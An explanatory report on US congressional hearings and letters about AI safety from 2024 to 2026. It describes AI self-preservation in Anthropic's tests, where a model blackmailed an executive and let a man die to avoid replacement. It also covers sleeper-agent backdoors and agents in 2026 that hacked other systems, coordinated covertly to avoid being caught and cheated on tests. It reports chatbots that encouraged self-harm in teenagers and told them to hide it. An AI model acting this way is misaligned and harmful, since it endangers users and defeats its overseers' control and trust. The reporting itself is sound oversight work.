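A week after Grassley's letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, asked more precise questions based on Kwon's reply. Kwon had written that OpenAI introduced an anonymous "Integrity Line" in March 2024. Warren and Trahan (2024) asked how many reports it had received, how many had reached the board, and whether the company had punished anyone who used it. Kwon had also cited an employee handbook that prohibited retaliation. Warren and Trahan asked for every version of the handbook since January 2022, and whether the handbook or the employment agreement would prevail if the two conflicted.

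On testing, Kwon had mentioned a Deployment Safety Board that approved the release of models above a certain capability threshold. Warren and Trahan also asked what the threshold was, who could overrule a safety decision, and whether the AI Safety Institute could delay or halt a release. They had in mind a 2022 incident in which Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without the safety board's approval. Microsoft denied this at first and later admitted it. They asked for an account of every other time an OpenAI product had bypassed safety protocols.

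They also raised Altman's personal investments, which the earlier letters had not covered. He had put more than $1 million into Rain AI, a chip startup, and OpenAI later signed a letter of intent to buy $51 million of its chips. Warren and Trahan suggested that such interests could give him a reason to release products quickly. They asked whether OpenAI had ever required him to sell a holding or stay out of a decision.

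It is unclear whether OpenAI answered either letter. Both asked for information that is harder to supply than assurances, such as internal records, counts and names of decision-makers. Grassley was in the minority, and Warren and Trahan wrote as individual members, so none of them could force OpenAI to answer.

### What OpenAI's replies were worth

OpenAI said it had already fixed much of what the senators complained about. It had opened the hotline in March and withdrawn the exit terms in May, and it said it had never enforced the threat to vested equity. LatestLY's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman announces safety updates* (2024) reported that Altman posted a public summary on August 1 that repeated the main points of Kwon's letter, including the 20 percent pledge and the talks with the AI Safety Institute.

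The senators therefore obtained a few new facts and a signed statement of OpenAI's position. The statement committed the company to a particular reading of the compute pledge, which reporters and later committees could check, and gave Warren and Trahan material for better questions. But the most damaging information came from anonymous sources and leaked documents, and OpenAI volunteered nothing comparable.

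Warren and Trahan had cited press reports that board members could not trust what Altman told them, and a court later learned more about this than they had. When Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland in 2026, former board member Helen Toner testified by video about Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 2023 memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported, so the testimony was not a finding against them. Still, Sutskever had to answer questions about his own memo, whereas OpenAI could choose which executive answered the senators.

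This problem continued in 2026, when Casar, a House Democrat, complained that OpenAI's response was "silent" on two of his questions. The 2024 letters were more useful as groundwork. Saunders, who had signed the June open letter, testified before the Senate that September. *Support grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, later cited the senator's letter as background to his whistleblower bill.

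## What did former insiders tell the Senate in September 2024?

On September 17, 2024, four former insiders testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's technology subcommittee: William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher; Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; Margaret Mitchell, who had started an AI ethics team at Google; and David Evan Harris, who had worked on elections and responsible AI at Meta. Blumenthal put all four under oath, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024). Hawley told them that the executives who had testified earlier always seemed to have "a very significant financial interest" in what they were saying.

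The former insiders had less reason to praise AI, but they weren't a neutral sample, since all four wanted Congress to regulate the industry and the panel included no employees who were content with their company's safety work. The witnesses also mixed what they had seen at work with forecasts and policy advice, and these deserve different amounts of trust. For example, Saunders was in a position to know whether OpenAI's access controls worked, but he could only estimate when AGI would arrive.

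### William Saunders on AGI and stolen models

William Saunders spent three years at OpenAI on the team that became Superalignment. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he used OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." He thought it was plausible that a company could build such a system "in as little as three years."

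Saunders's main evidence was OpenAI's o1 model, announced a few days earlier. He said OpenAI's systems had gone from failing to qualify for an international computer science competition to winning a gold medal. He had trained for that competition for years in high school, and the model did better than he had. The result was impressive, but competition problems have clear instructions and answers that judges can check, unlike most paid work. Saunders acknowledged that "significant gaps" remained.

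At the end of the hearing, he put the chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years at 10 percent or more, though he said it would probably take longer. He said that many people inside OpenAI talked in similar terms. He did not explain how he had reached the figure.

Saunders wrote from first-hand experience that, for long periods, vulnerabilities at OpenAI would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" get around the access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. If that is right, a foreign government would have needed to recruit only one of those engineers to get the models. He told the senators that OpenAI was reluctant to adopt security measures that made more work for researchers, because it wanted to maintain what it called "research velocity."

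He did not say when the vulnerabilities existed, whether anyone had used them, or whether OpenAI had fixed them, and no senator asked. His allegation was the most specific new one of the afternoon, and a few questions would have made it much easier to check.

Saunders also expected AI systems to become harder to control as they grew more capable. Human supervisors train current systems by rewarding them when they appear to do the right thing. A more capable system might find ways to manipulate its supervisors, or hide its misbehavior until after its release. The Superalignment team was supposed to find a training method that would still work on such systems, but Saunders wrote that its members "had to figure it out as we went along."

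He described a similar problem with testing. OpenAI would promise customers a release date and then fit the safety work into whatever time was left. He credited the company with pioneering tests for dangerous capabilities and cited its finding that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. He worried that rushed testing would miss a more dangerous capability in a later model. He said he resigned because he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI by itself.

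### Helen Toner on what companies believe

Helen Toner served on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 until November 2023. *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) argued that insiders and outsiders disagreed most about AGI. Policymakers often treated it as science fiction or marketing, while many scientists and engineers at the leading companies considered it achievable within 10 or 20 years, and some thought it could take as little as one to three.

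Toner was reporting other people's forecasts, and wrote that she did not know how long there was to prepare. In his opening statement, Blumenthal mentioned 10 or 20 years and then said that "now one to three years has been the latest prediction," as if expectations had suddenly shortened. But in her account, different people held the two views at the same time.

Toner's case for acting did not depend on the shorter estimate. The companies often argued that it was too early to regulate because the science of AI safety was immature. Toner agreed that the science was immature. There was no agreed method for measuring how close a system was to AGI or how dangerous it was. But she thought this was a reason to act, since the companies were releasing more capable systems to hundreds of millions of people anyway.

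Toner also wrote that her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line." Blumenthal asked what she had in mind. Bound by confidentiality obligations, she cited Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India and the hurried launch of GPT-4o, which took place after she had left. The press had already covered both, so her answer added little new information, but a former director had now cited them under oath.

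Hawley read Toner an assurance from Altman that OpenAI conducted extensive testing before any release, brought in outside experts and built in "robust safety and monitoring systems," and asked whether it was accurate. Toner said the company's activities could accurately be described that way, but the important questions were how much testing was enough, who decided, and what incentives they had. A safety team might help design a product from the start, or it might receive the product a couple of weeks before launch. Altman's statement would be true in both cases, so senators could learn very little from it.

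Hawley also asked about China, which other witnesses had cited as a reason for Congress to do almost nothing. Toner called this an "all-purpose excuse." She said China was regulating its own AI industry heavily and faced a weak economy and American restrictions on chip exports. She did not think it was about to overtake the United States.

### Margaret Mitchell on data and promotions

Mitchell traced her concern to 2015, when she was a researcher at Microsoft. She showed an image-description system a series of photographs of an oil terminal explosion that had wounded dozens of people. The system commented on how great it was, because its training data leaned toward cheerful descriptions. In *Written Testimony*, Mitchell (2024) used the episode to show how easily developers could overlook the connection between their data and their products' effect on people.

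Mitchell joined Google in 2016 and found that promotions and raises depended heavily on launching things. Employees who prevented a harm had trouble proving that it would otherwise have happened. Her solution was to turn documentation into something employees could launch. She and her colleagues introduced model cards, which describe what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups of people. Other companies later adopted them.

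Harris had heard the same complaint at Facebook, where an acquaintance avoided safety teams because "you can never show impact" in a performance review. Saunders said release dates at OpenAI limited the time safety staff had for their work. The three accounts are more convincing together than any one alone because they come from different companies and agree fairly closely. They can't show how common the problem was, since the subcommittee had invited known critics.

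Mitchell's main technical point was that developers rarely study their training data. She told Senator Alex Padilla that building a model was like baking a cake without knowing what each ingredient does. She proposed controlled experiments in which researchers change the data, increase the size of the model in steps, and record how its behavior changes. With enough results, developers could predict what a model would do before training it.

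She also advised Congress not to write laws that require a model to be "accurate," because in machine learning accuracy is one measure among many and often the wrong one. In cancer screening, for example, the share of real cancers that a system catches may matter more than how often it raises a false alarm. She preferred rules about what companies must demonstrate to rules about how they build their systems. She told the subcommittee that a ban on inferring people's gender could stop a developer from checking whether a model discriminates by gender.

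### David Evan Harris on lobbying

Harris worked at Facebook and its parent company Meta from 2018 to 2023, on two teams that he said no longer existed. He then helped write two California bills on election deepfakes, which were awaiting the governor's signature when he testified.

*Written Testimony of David Evan Harris* (Harris, 2024) includes attached statements on regulation from ten chief executives, including Altman, Sundar Pichai of Google's parent company Alphabet, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Harris said that lobbyists in California, some working for individual companies and others for trade groups, were asking legislators to do the opposite of what such statements suggested. At the last minute, they would ask legislators to change each "shall" in a bill to "may," which turns a duty into a suggestion. He said legislators also sometimes told a bill's backers to weaken it before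 it could advance, and this could happen several times.

Harris spoke from experience, but he named no company, bill or amendment, so the senators had nothing to verify. His quotations from executives prove less than he implied, because most of the executives had endorsed regulation in general, and a company can sincerely want one law while opposing another. Arvind Krishna of IBM supported regulation only "as long as it is light touch." Comparing successive drafts of the California bills with the lobbyists' written requests would provide much better evidence.

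Harris was also skeptical of voluntary promises. He said that at least two of the biggest technology companies used a metaphor in which regulators are a bear chasing a group of people. The bear eats the slowest, so a company only has to stay ahead of one competitor. He also gave the example of Facebook, which cut back on viral videos in 2018 to make time on the site "well spent." TikTok took the audience, and Facebook later brought similar videos back to compete. Saunders and Toner described much the same competitive pressure in AI.

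### Was AGI the right question?

Blumenthal closed the hearing by asking the witnesses when AI would be as smart as people. Saunders gave his 10 percent estimate. Harris replied that the answer "might not be that important" for the senators. He had attended conferences organized by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, with hundreds of researchers who were trying to stop AI from wiping out humanity. Harris worked on bias and deepfakes, but he found that these researchers wanted nearly the same policies he did: licensing, registration, liability and labels on AI-generated content.

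Mitchell objected to the idea of AGI. She said she did not know what it would mean for a system to have human-level intelligence. In her written testimony, she had called "general purpose" a myth because developers who use the phrase are not specifying which tasks they mean. She preferred systems built for particular tasks, which are easier to test and control. Toner had partly anticipated this objection. She wrote that Congress did not need a perfect definition because companies were spending billions of dollars on machines that could do a growing share of human work, whatever anyone called them.

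Blumenthal agreed with Harris that Congress should act on the harms already visible. That is reasonable but not sufficient, though some policies do address both present harms and future risks. An employee might need legal protection to report either a biased hiring tool or a dangerous AI agent. But labeling AI-generated images will not stop an agent from breaking into a company's network, and better protection against model theft will not help a teenager whose classmates have made a fake nude of her. The pace of AI development also matters. When Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public, Toner said it depended "entirely" on how fast the company's research progressed.

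Mitchell's research program also did not fully address Saunders's worry. She argued that a model was most likely to use weapons and lie about it if its training data contained something similar, so studying the data would help with both present and catastrophic harms. But Saunders was worried about systems that invent new ways to deceive their supervisors, and studying the data will not be enough if models can do things that have no close parallel in it. Mitchell noted that researchers disagreed about whether they can.

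Harris and Mitchell disagreed more sharply about open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Harris criticized the model-sharing company Hugging Face for hosting copies of an image generator whose training data, he said, had included child sexual abuse material. Mitchell, who worked there but was testifying for herself, said she hadn't known about this and would follow up with him. Blumenthal then asked how Congress should think about open source. Mitchell thought openness was a matter of degree, since a host could require users to identify themselves or complete training before getting access. Harris wanted no exemptions for open models in any AI law, because a developer can't recall a model after releasing it.

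### What the senators pressed

Four Democrats and three Republicans asked questions, few of which were about AGI. Members of both parties distrusted the companies, and they differed more by individual interest than by party.

Among the Republicans, Hawley concentrated on Altman's credibility, and John Kennedy of Louisiana was the most doubtful about regulation. Kennedy asked what good a license would do, whether it would require a new agency, and why existing liability law was inadequate. Toner answered that it was unclear which company in the chain from developer to user should pay for a harm, and that liability law had not worked especially well for ordinary software. Kennedy also complained that the public didn't understand the witnesses, and that often he didn't either. The witnesses did try to make themselves understood. CITP Blog's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, written by someone who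 attended, describes the testimony as "chock-full of analogies."

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted a federal privacy law that would override state laws. She then asked whether systems that act pose different threats from systems that think. Toner said that companies were already turning chatbots into agents by adding a little software. She called the results "pretty basic" but said that, as far as she knew, all the top AI companies were working on them. Blackburn's question was the closest that afternoon to the events that Hawley's subcommittee would investigate two years later.

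Among the Democrats, Dick Durbin of Illinois asked how the government could regulate an industry without comparable expertise. Mitchell said pay was an obstacle because large companies were offering packages worth a million dollars. Toner said she knew people who wanted government jobs but had found the hiring process impossible. Padilla asked about the AI Safety Institute's new testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Toner and Mitchell welcomed the agreements but had not seen the details. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota asked about payment for journalists and about election deepfakes, on which she already had bills. Blumenthal asked about the widest range of topics, from employee incentives to child sexual abuse material.

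### What the witnesses asked Congress to do

Blumenthal and Hawley had already proposed a framework that included licenses for companies developing high-risk AI, an independent oversight body, liability and watermarks. Blumenthal thanked the witnesses for supporting its principles, but only Harris asked for developers to be licensed. Toner praised the senators' work on the framework but proposed licenses for auditors rather than developers.

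| Request | Who made it | What it would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing of AI developers | Harris | A license that a company could lose by violating a code of conduct |
| Third-party testing and audits | Toner, Saunders, Mitchell | Tests before and after release, with confidential access for auditors |
| Whistleblower protection | Toner, Saunders, Mitchell | A clear government contact, and protection for reporting dangers that break no law |
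| Disclosure by developers | Toner, Saunders, Mitchell | Information about training data, test results and risks |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Harris, Mitchell | Marks that are hard to remove, including invisible ones |
| Clearer liability | Harris, Toner, Mitchell | Rules on who pays when AI causes harm |
| Public research and expertise | Toner, Mitchell, Harris | Money for measurement and safety research, and easier or better-paid government hiring |

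To limit the burden on companies, Saunders suggested that developers test each system for dangerous capabilities and face stricter requirements only once a system reached a defined level. Companies had begun to adopt voluntary policies of this kind. Saunders wanted the rules set in advance because he expected that a company would find it very hard to hold back after spending billions of dollars on a system.

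### How the claims stood in late 2026

Only the shortest forecast's date had passed. Toner said some insiders thought AGI might be one year away, which meant September 2025. No system available then outperformed people at most economically valuable work. Saunders's three years run until September 2027. He called that date plausible but a later one more likely, so he will not have been clearly wrong if AGI has not arrived by then. The estimates of 10 to 20 years cover 2034 to 2044.

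Saunders's warnings about what AI systems might do have held up better. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, Mitchell's employer at the time of the hearing. According to a September letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), OpenAI and outside auditors reported that the agents had shown concern about being caught and had set up their own message board to coordinate while they looked for security flaws in other companies' systems and for ways to cheat on performance tests.

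Saunders had told the Senate to expect autonomous cyberattacks and hidden misbehavior, and both had now appeared in some form. The agents were far more capable than the "pretty basic" ones Toner had described. But Saunders had associated these dangers with AGI and catastrophe, and the break-in was far from catastrophic. It also didn't settle his disagreement with Mitchell, because a model could learn both hacking and cheating from the many existing texts about them.

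Saunders's claim that employees could have stolen GPT-4 still rests on his word. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) reported on security at the company two months before the hearing, but it does not confirm the flaw he described. In September 2026, Casar accused OpenAI of "improper sandboxing and flawed cybersecurity practices." Sandboxing is meant to keep a model from getting out of its test environment, and a company can do it badly while still preventing employees from taking a model.

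OpenAI does not appear to have answered the testimony directly. The day before the hearing, it announced that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that Altman would leave the committee and that its powers would grow. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee had just finished a 90-day review, which is enough to explain the date. OpenAI may still have timed the announcement around the hearing, which had been public since the previous week.

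The change did address Toner's question about who decides whether a product is safe enough. OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a major release until safety concerns were resolved. But the committee was still an internal guardrail of the kind she had called fragile, and the change did not give independent testers the access Saunders wanted for them. In his September 2026 letter, Blumenthal wrote that he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of its agents' failures.

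## How did loss of control come up at a 2025 hearing on China?

On June 25, 2025, nine months after the former insiders testified in the Senate, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The committee said in its advance notice, *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025), that it would examine how America could outpace authoritarian regimes in AI. Several members asked about loss of control anyway. The official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), shows how often they did so and how the rivalry with China shaped their questions.

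### Clark, Beall and Mahnken

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and its head of policy, said that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI and needed to, but that it also had to get safety right. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) compared powerful AI to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could be built by late 2026 or early 2027. He warned that people could misuse AI, for instance to make biological weapons, and that AI systems could do things their creators never intended. He said that American companies could manage these risks at home, but that nobody could manage them in China.

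Clark asked Congress for stronger controls on chip exports, more federal capacity to test AI models, and faster adoption of AI by government agencies. Export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and all 18 US intelligence agencies already used the company's models. Clark therefore had more at stake commercially than the former insiders who testified in 2024, though this doesn't make his advice wrong.

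Mark Beall, president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. He told the committee that the United States was in two races with China. The first was for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage. The second was the race to superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of very advanced systems.

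Beall (2025) had written in his prepared text that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived", and that the United States and China might need a treaty. He softened this at the hearing by leaving out both points. He proposed a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable systems appeared imminent, and told members he was not suggesting Facebook friend requests. He may have expected a committee created to confront the Chinese Communist Party to dislike the idea of a treaty.

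He also added a request that was not in the written version, for a classified government program to measure the risks of losing control of AI and of people using it as a weapon. Clark similarly suggested that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, test models for unintended behavior as well as national security risks.

Thomas Mahnken, who heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank, treated AI as part of a long military and political competition. Mahnken (2025), in *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party*, called China a "fast follower" that improves on other countries' innovations. He thought the United States could fail by slowing down out of fear until China overtook it, or by carelessly letting China take its innovations and data. On control, he worried that Chinese generals might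 trust an algorithm's plan for victory and start a war they could not win.

### The film clip and the blackmail test

Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, brought up loss of control before any witness spoke. He played a clip that he said came from *The Matrix* and described it as the last of humankind fighting "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control." He said the army was a form of AGI and that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, which would "inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us."

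Krishnamoorthi discussed the danger of AI that nobody controls and, within a few sentences, the danger of AI under Beijing's control. The two dangers call for different responses. Reaching AGI before China might protect Americans from Chinese surveillance, but it could make a loss of control more likely if developers skip tests to stay ahead.

Krishnamoorthi also said in his opening statement, before the witnesses testified, that he was working on an AGI Safety Act. The bill would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. The blogger thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, agreed with the aim but pointed out that nobody knows how to ensure either.

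Much of the discussion that followed concerned an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company. Anthropic gave Claude emails implying that an executive would soon replace it with another AI system and that the executive was having an affair. In some scenarios, Claude tried to avoid being replaced by threatening to reveal the affair. Clark said that models from every major AI lab behaved similarly when tested, but that this had not yet happened in the real world.

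Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should worry that his computer could turn on him and use his banking data. Clark said no, because AI companies do this kind of research, publish it and increasingly work on it with the government. This answer was weak because publishing a fault does not fix it. Clark could have reassured him more by repeating that the setup was extreme and artificial. No member asked how often Claude had tried blackmail or what Anthropic had changed afterward, so the committee could not tell whether the failure was rare or common.

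Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave one way for six months and then another. Clark said Anthropic's research had shown that a developer can hide a "sleeper agent" in a model, so that the model seems normal until a particular word or phrase activates the hidden behavior. He estimated that one of the company's teams would need a month to test a model for this, and Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

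In his written testimony, Clark had concluded from the sleeper-agent research that there was "a need for trust in AI model developers." That conclusion serves developers' interests. It also means Congress could expect less from the federal testing he recommended, because government testers would face the same difficulty.

Krishnamoorthi raised a second Anthropic experiment, in which an AI named Alex learned that a man named Kyle wanted to replace it. Krishnamoorthi said that Alex had let Kyle die when given the opportunity. Clark first replied that Anthropic puts its models into "edge-case scenarios" and studies what they do, then said "Correct" when Krishnamoorthi pressed him for a yes.

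### Who would control superintelligence?

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors. As he understood it, this would soon be possible, and AI might solve problems in ways people could not always control. He wanted to know how the United States could benefit from it while keeping it from China. Clark replied that nobody would want an AI system to design its own successor if that system occasionally tries blackmail.

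Moran also asked Beall what red line China must not cross. Beall said the danger would start when an AGI-level system could build its own successors, and he did not limit this to Chinese systems. Moran agreed, recalled how America had established itself as a superpower, and said the country had to win the race. He seems to have taken Beall's warning as another reason for the United States to build such a system first.

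Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, predicted that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone else. He assumed that the country would control what it had built, which Beall had questioned earlier that morning. But Torres directed his questions to Clark, who talked about private companies, energy and computing power, and the committee didn't ask anyone to compare the two views.

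Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, came closest to asking for that comparison. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, with global consequences "regardless of whether we get our own houses into order." She also asked whether a loss of control by any state, including the United States, could create an independent AI actor the whole world would have to deal with. If so, winning the AI race would not remove the danger, and Americans would have reason to want Chinese developers to be careful too. Tokuda had already spent most of her time on agency budgets and the cost of infrastructure, so she asked for the answer in writing.

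### Safety and speed

Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members." He said anyone who felt no urgency was not paying attention. But he concluded that the country had to win, and he first asked about the risks of putting data centers abroad. He then told Clark that safety and speed seemed to conflict, and asked how much getting safety right might hurt America's chances.

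Clark said Anthropic had not seen a tradeoff so far. He argued that people buy cars because they have airbags and seat belts, and that American AI would likewise sell better if customers could rely on it. But Mahnken agreed with Johnson that too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down. He also suspected, without giving evidence, that no similar conversation about the risks was taking place in China.

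Clark's comparison works for faults that hurt the customer, because customers will pay to avoid them. A company has less commercial reason to prevent harm to everyone else. Saunders had told the Senate that OpenAI's release dates left too little time for testing. thezvi thought Clark was mostly right about the present but expected far more real tradeoffs later.

Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether some high-risk uses of AI should require checks by a third party, even if that party only verified that a company met its own standards. Clark said the question illustrated the challenge of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible." He thought it was too early for mandatory checks because experts first had to design and agree on the tests, ideally within a year.

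This did not fully answer Khanna, because an auditor could check a company against its own standards without waiting for national ones. The schedule was also tight. Clark had told another member he expected "truly transformative technology" at the end of 2026, so if the tests were ready in June 2026, Congress would have about six months to decide whether to require them.

### How many members raised loss of control?

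Fourteen of the 16 members present spoke. The table groups them by the main subject of their remarks, except that anyone who raised loss of control appears in the first row.

| Subject | Members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Krishnamoorthi, Dunn, Tokuda, Moran | 4 |
| Other questions of safety or limits on AI | Johnson, Moulton, Khanna | 3 |
| Chips, energy, espionage or competition | Moolenaar, Torres, Hinson, Nunn | 4 |
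| State AI laws, propaganda or jobs | LaHood, Carson, Brown | 3 |

The four speakers in the first row were two Democrats and two Republicans, so the concern was bipartisan. Some placements are debatable. For example, Seth Moulton proposed an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit what adversaries might do with AI "at the extremes", but he was talking mainly about weapons. A generous count, including the second row, would come to half the speakers.

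The count also overstates the time spent on loss of control. Krishnamoorthi asked about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and chip exports before he reached the Alex experiment, and Tokuda left no time for an answer. In the last row, Darin LaHood also asked about the race, specifically whether the lack of a moratorium on state AI laws would hurt America's chances. The Senate rejected the proposed moratorium the following week.

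### Was Congress taking AGI seriously?

Some observers thought the hearing marked a change. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, published that week in the newsletter Transformer, said members had shown an awareness that would have been "unthinkable just months ago." It acknowledged that this might be wishful thinking, since interest had also surged in spring 2023 and Congress still seemed ready to block state AI laws. Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quoted, called the hearing "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history."

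thezvi was more critical. Most of the talk, in his view, simply assumed that what mattered was whether democracy or authoritarianism won. He also thought that Clark had held back information that members needed, though he concluded that the hearing was a start.

News coverage focused on the AI race. The Independent reported that witnesses had told the committee the United States must win it. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* quoted Krishnamoorthi's warning about a "nightmare scenario" but placed it directly after his remark about China dominating AGI. The article did not mention the film clip or the blackmail test, so readers probably thought he meant Chinese AI.

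There is good evidence that some members understood the problem, but they probably had not learned about it at the hearing. Krishnamoorthi mentioned a previous meeting with Clark. Dunn greeted Clark as an acquaintance and quoted from his newsletter. Both men had evidently encountered Anthropic's research and been in contact with Clark earlier, so the hearing is better evidence that members were already interested than that it set the agenda.

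### The written answers and later hearings

Clark submitted written answers on September 10, 2025, 11 weeks after the hearing. In *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025), he replied to Moulton and to Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, but did not answer Tokuda's question. It is unclear whether Beall or Mahnken ever replied to her.

Moulton asked which international norms for military AI should be non-negotiable and how the United States could establish them. Clark recommended keeping people involved in high-risk decisions. To establish such norms, he suggested stronger export controls, faster adoption of AI by American security agencies, and a permanent legal basis for CAISI. None of these steps involved negotiating with China, although Moulton had called at the hearing for an international agreement.

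Stevens asked mostly about DeepSeek. In one question, she stated that American models like Claude consistently refused dangerous requests that DeepSeek's R1 model answered. Clark's figures showed that Claude was clearly more cautious than R1, but did not refuse consistently. In Anthropic's tests, an updated R1 refused only four of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. Clark also wrote that the R1 models were not capable enough to create materially new national security risks.

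Clark wrote that Anthropic was "very concerned" by a recent decision to license Nvidia's H20 chip for sale to China, just before the period when the company expected very powerful AI to emerge.

The committee returned to AI on April 16, 2026, with a hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". *Transcript of Representative André Carson's Opening Statement* lists Kyle Chan, Dmitri Alperovitch and Yusuf Mahmood, all from think tanks, as witnesses. One concern was distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, had accused DeepSeek of this in June 2025.

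Mahmood (2026) cited Google and Anthropic publications on distillation and a letter that OpenAI had sent the committee in February. American AI companies have a commercial interest in telling Congress about rivals who copy their models. A committee on China can therefore expect more help from them on that subject than senators received in 2024 when they asked OpenAI about its own safety work.

Exactly a year after the "Algorithms and Authoritarians" hearing, the committee held a hearing on Chinese economic espionage and influence in American states and cities, according to Small Wars Journal's *China’s Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States* (2026). Theft and espionage fit the committee's assignment better than loss of control.

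Beall's audience was more receptive at a House roundtable in 2026. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether the AI race meant that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to a press report published by Representative Min's office.

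## What followed the 2025 hearings on chatbots and children?

On September 16, 2025, three parents told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee what AI chatbots had said to their children, two of whom had died by suicide. The parents had the chat logs and described events that had already happened, while witnesses at the hearings on AGI had spent much of their time forecasting. Seven and a half months later, the full committee voted 22–0 for a bill to keep minors away from companion chatbots, which act as friends or romantic partners. Congress does not appear to have passed any law on chatbots and children by early December 2026.

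### Meta's internal rules

In April 2025, Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal wrote to Meta about a Wall Street Journal report that Meta's chatbots would hold sexually explicit conversations with minors. Blackburn later said the company had sent back nothing "worth anything." She quoted an unnamed Meta spokesperson who had called the reported use "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical."

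In August, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules permitted "romantic" and "sensual" exchanges with children. On August 15, Hawley (2025) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, telling him to preserve the relevant records and produce documents. He said Meta had confirmed the reports and withdrawn the rules only after they became public. *‘Kids Deserve Protection’* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, announced that his subcommittee would investigate whether Meta's AI products enabled criminal harm to children and whether the company had misled the public.

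A Meta spokesperson, quoted in AFP's *Meta probed over AI chatbot talk with children* (2025), replied that the company had clear policies and that "those policies prohibit content that sexualizes children." This did not contradict the Reuters report, because the statement was in the present tense and Meta had already withdrawn the rules.

Other officials pressed Meta too. *Senators press Meta on AI chatbots* (Chalfant, 2025) describes a letter from senators of both parties, including Schatz, Hawley and Katie Britt of Alabama. By late August, Meta had changed its chatbots' training so they would not discuss self-harm, eating disorders or sexual topics with teenagers. BABL AI's *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns* attributes the change to criticism from both parties and a letter from 44 state attorneys general.

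The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, also acted before the hearing. Tech Policy Press' *Critical Questions for Congress in Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025) reported that the commission had just begun an inquiry into seven chatbot providers, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI. The commission demanded details of how they built, tested and made money from their systems. The hearing did not prompt this inquiry or Meta's August changes.

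### What the parents said

The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), records sworn testimony from the three parents and two experts.

Matthew Raine's son Adam died in April 2025 at 16. Adam had started using ChatGPT for homework, and within months it had become his closest companion. Raine said it discouraged Adam from letting his family find out what he was planning and offered to write a suicide note. By Raine's count, it mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. ChatGPT also referred Adam to a suicide hotline several times but continued the conversation when he ignored the suggestion. Raine blamed OpenAI's hurried testing of GPT-4o, whose launch had drawn complaints in 2024, and said the company should withdraw the model if it could not guarantee that ChatGPT was safe.

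Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died in 2024 at age 14 after a long relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI. She said the company's chatbots had engaged him in sexual role play and posed as licensed psychotherapists. Her lawyers had seen the messages he sent just before his death, but she had not, because Character.AI claimed they were trade secrets.

The third parent testified as Jane Doe. Her teenage son had survived and was living in a residential treatment center. She said Character.AI chatbots introduced him to self-harm, told him to hide it, and suggested that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. The family had set up parental controls, and he had no social media accounts.

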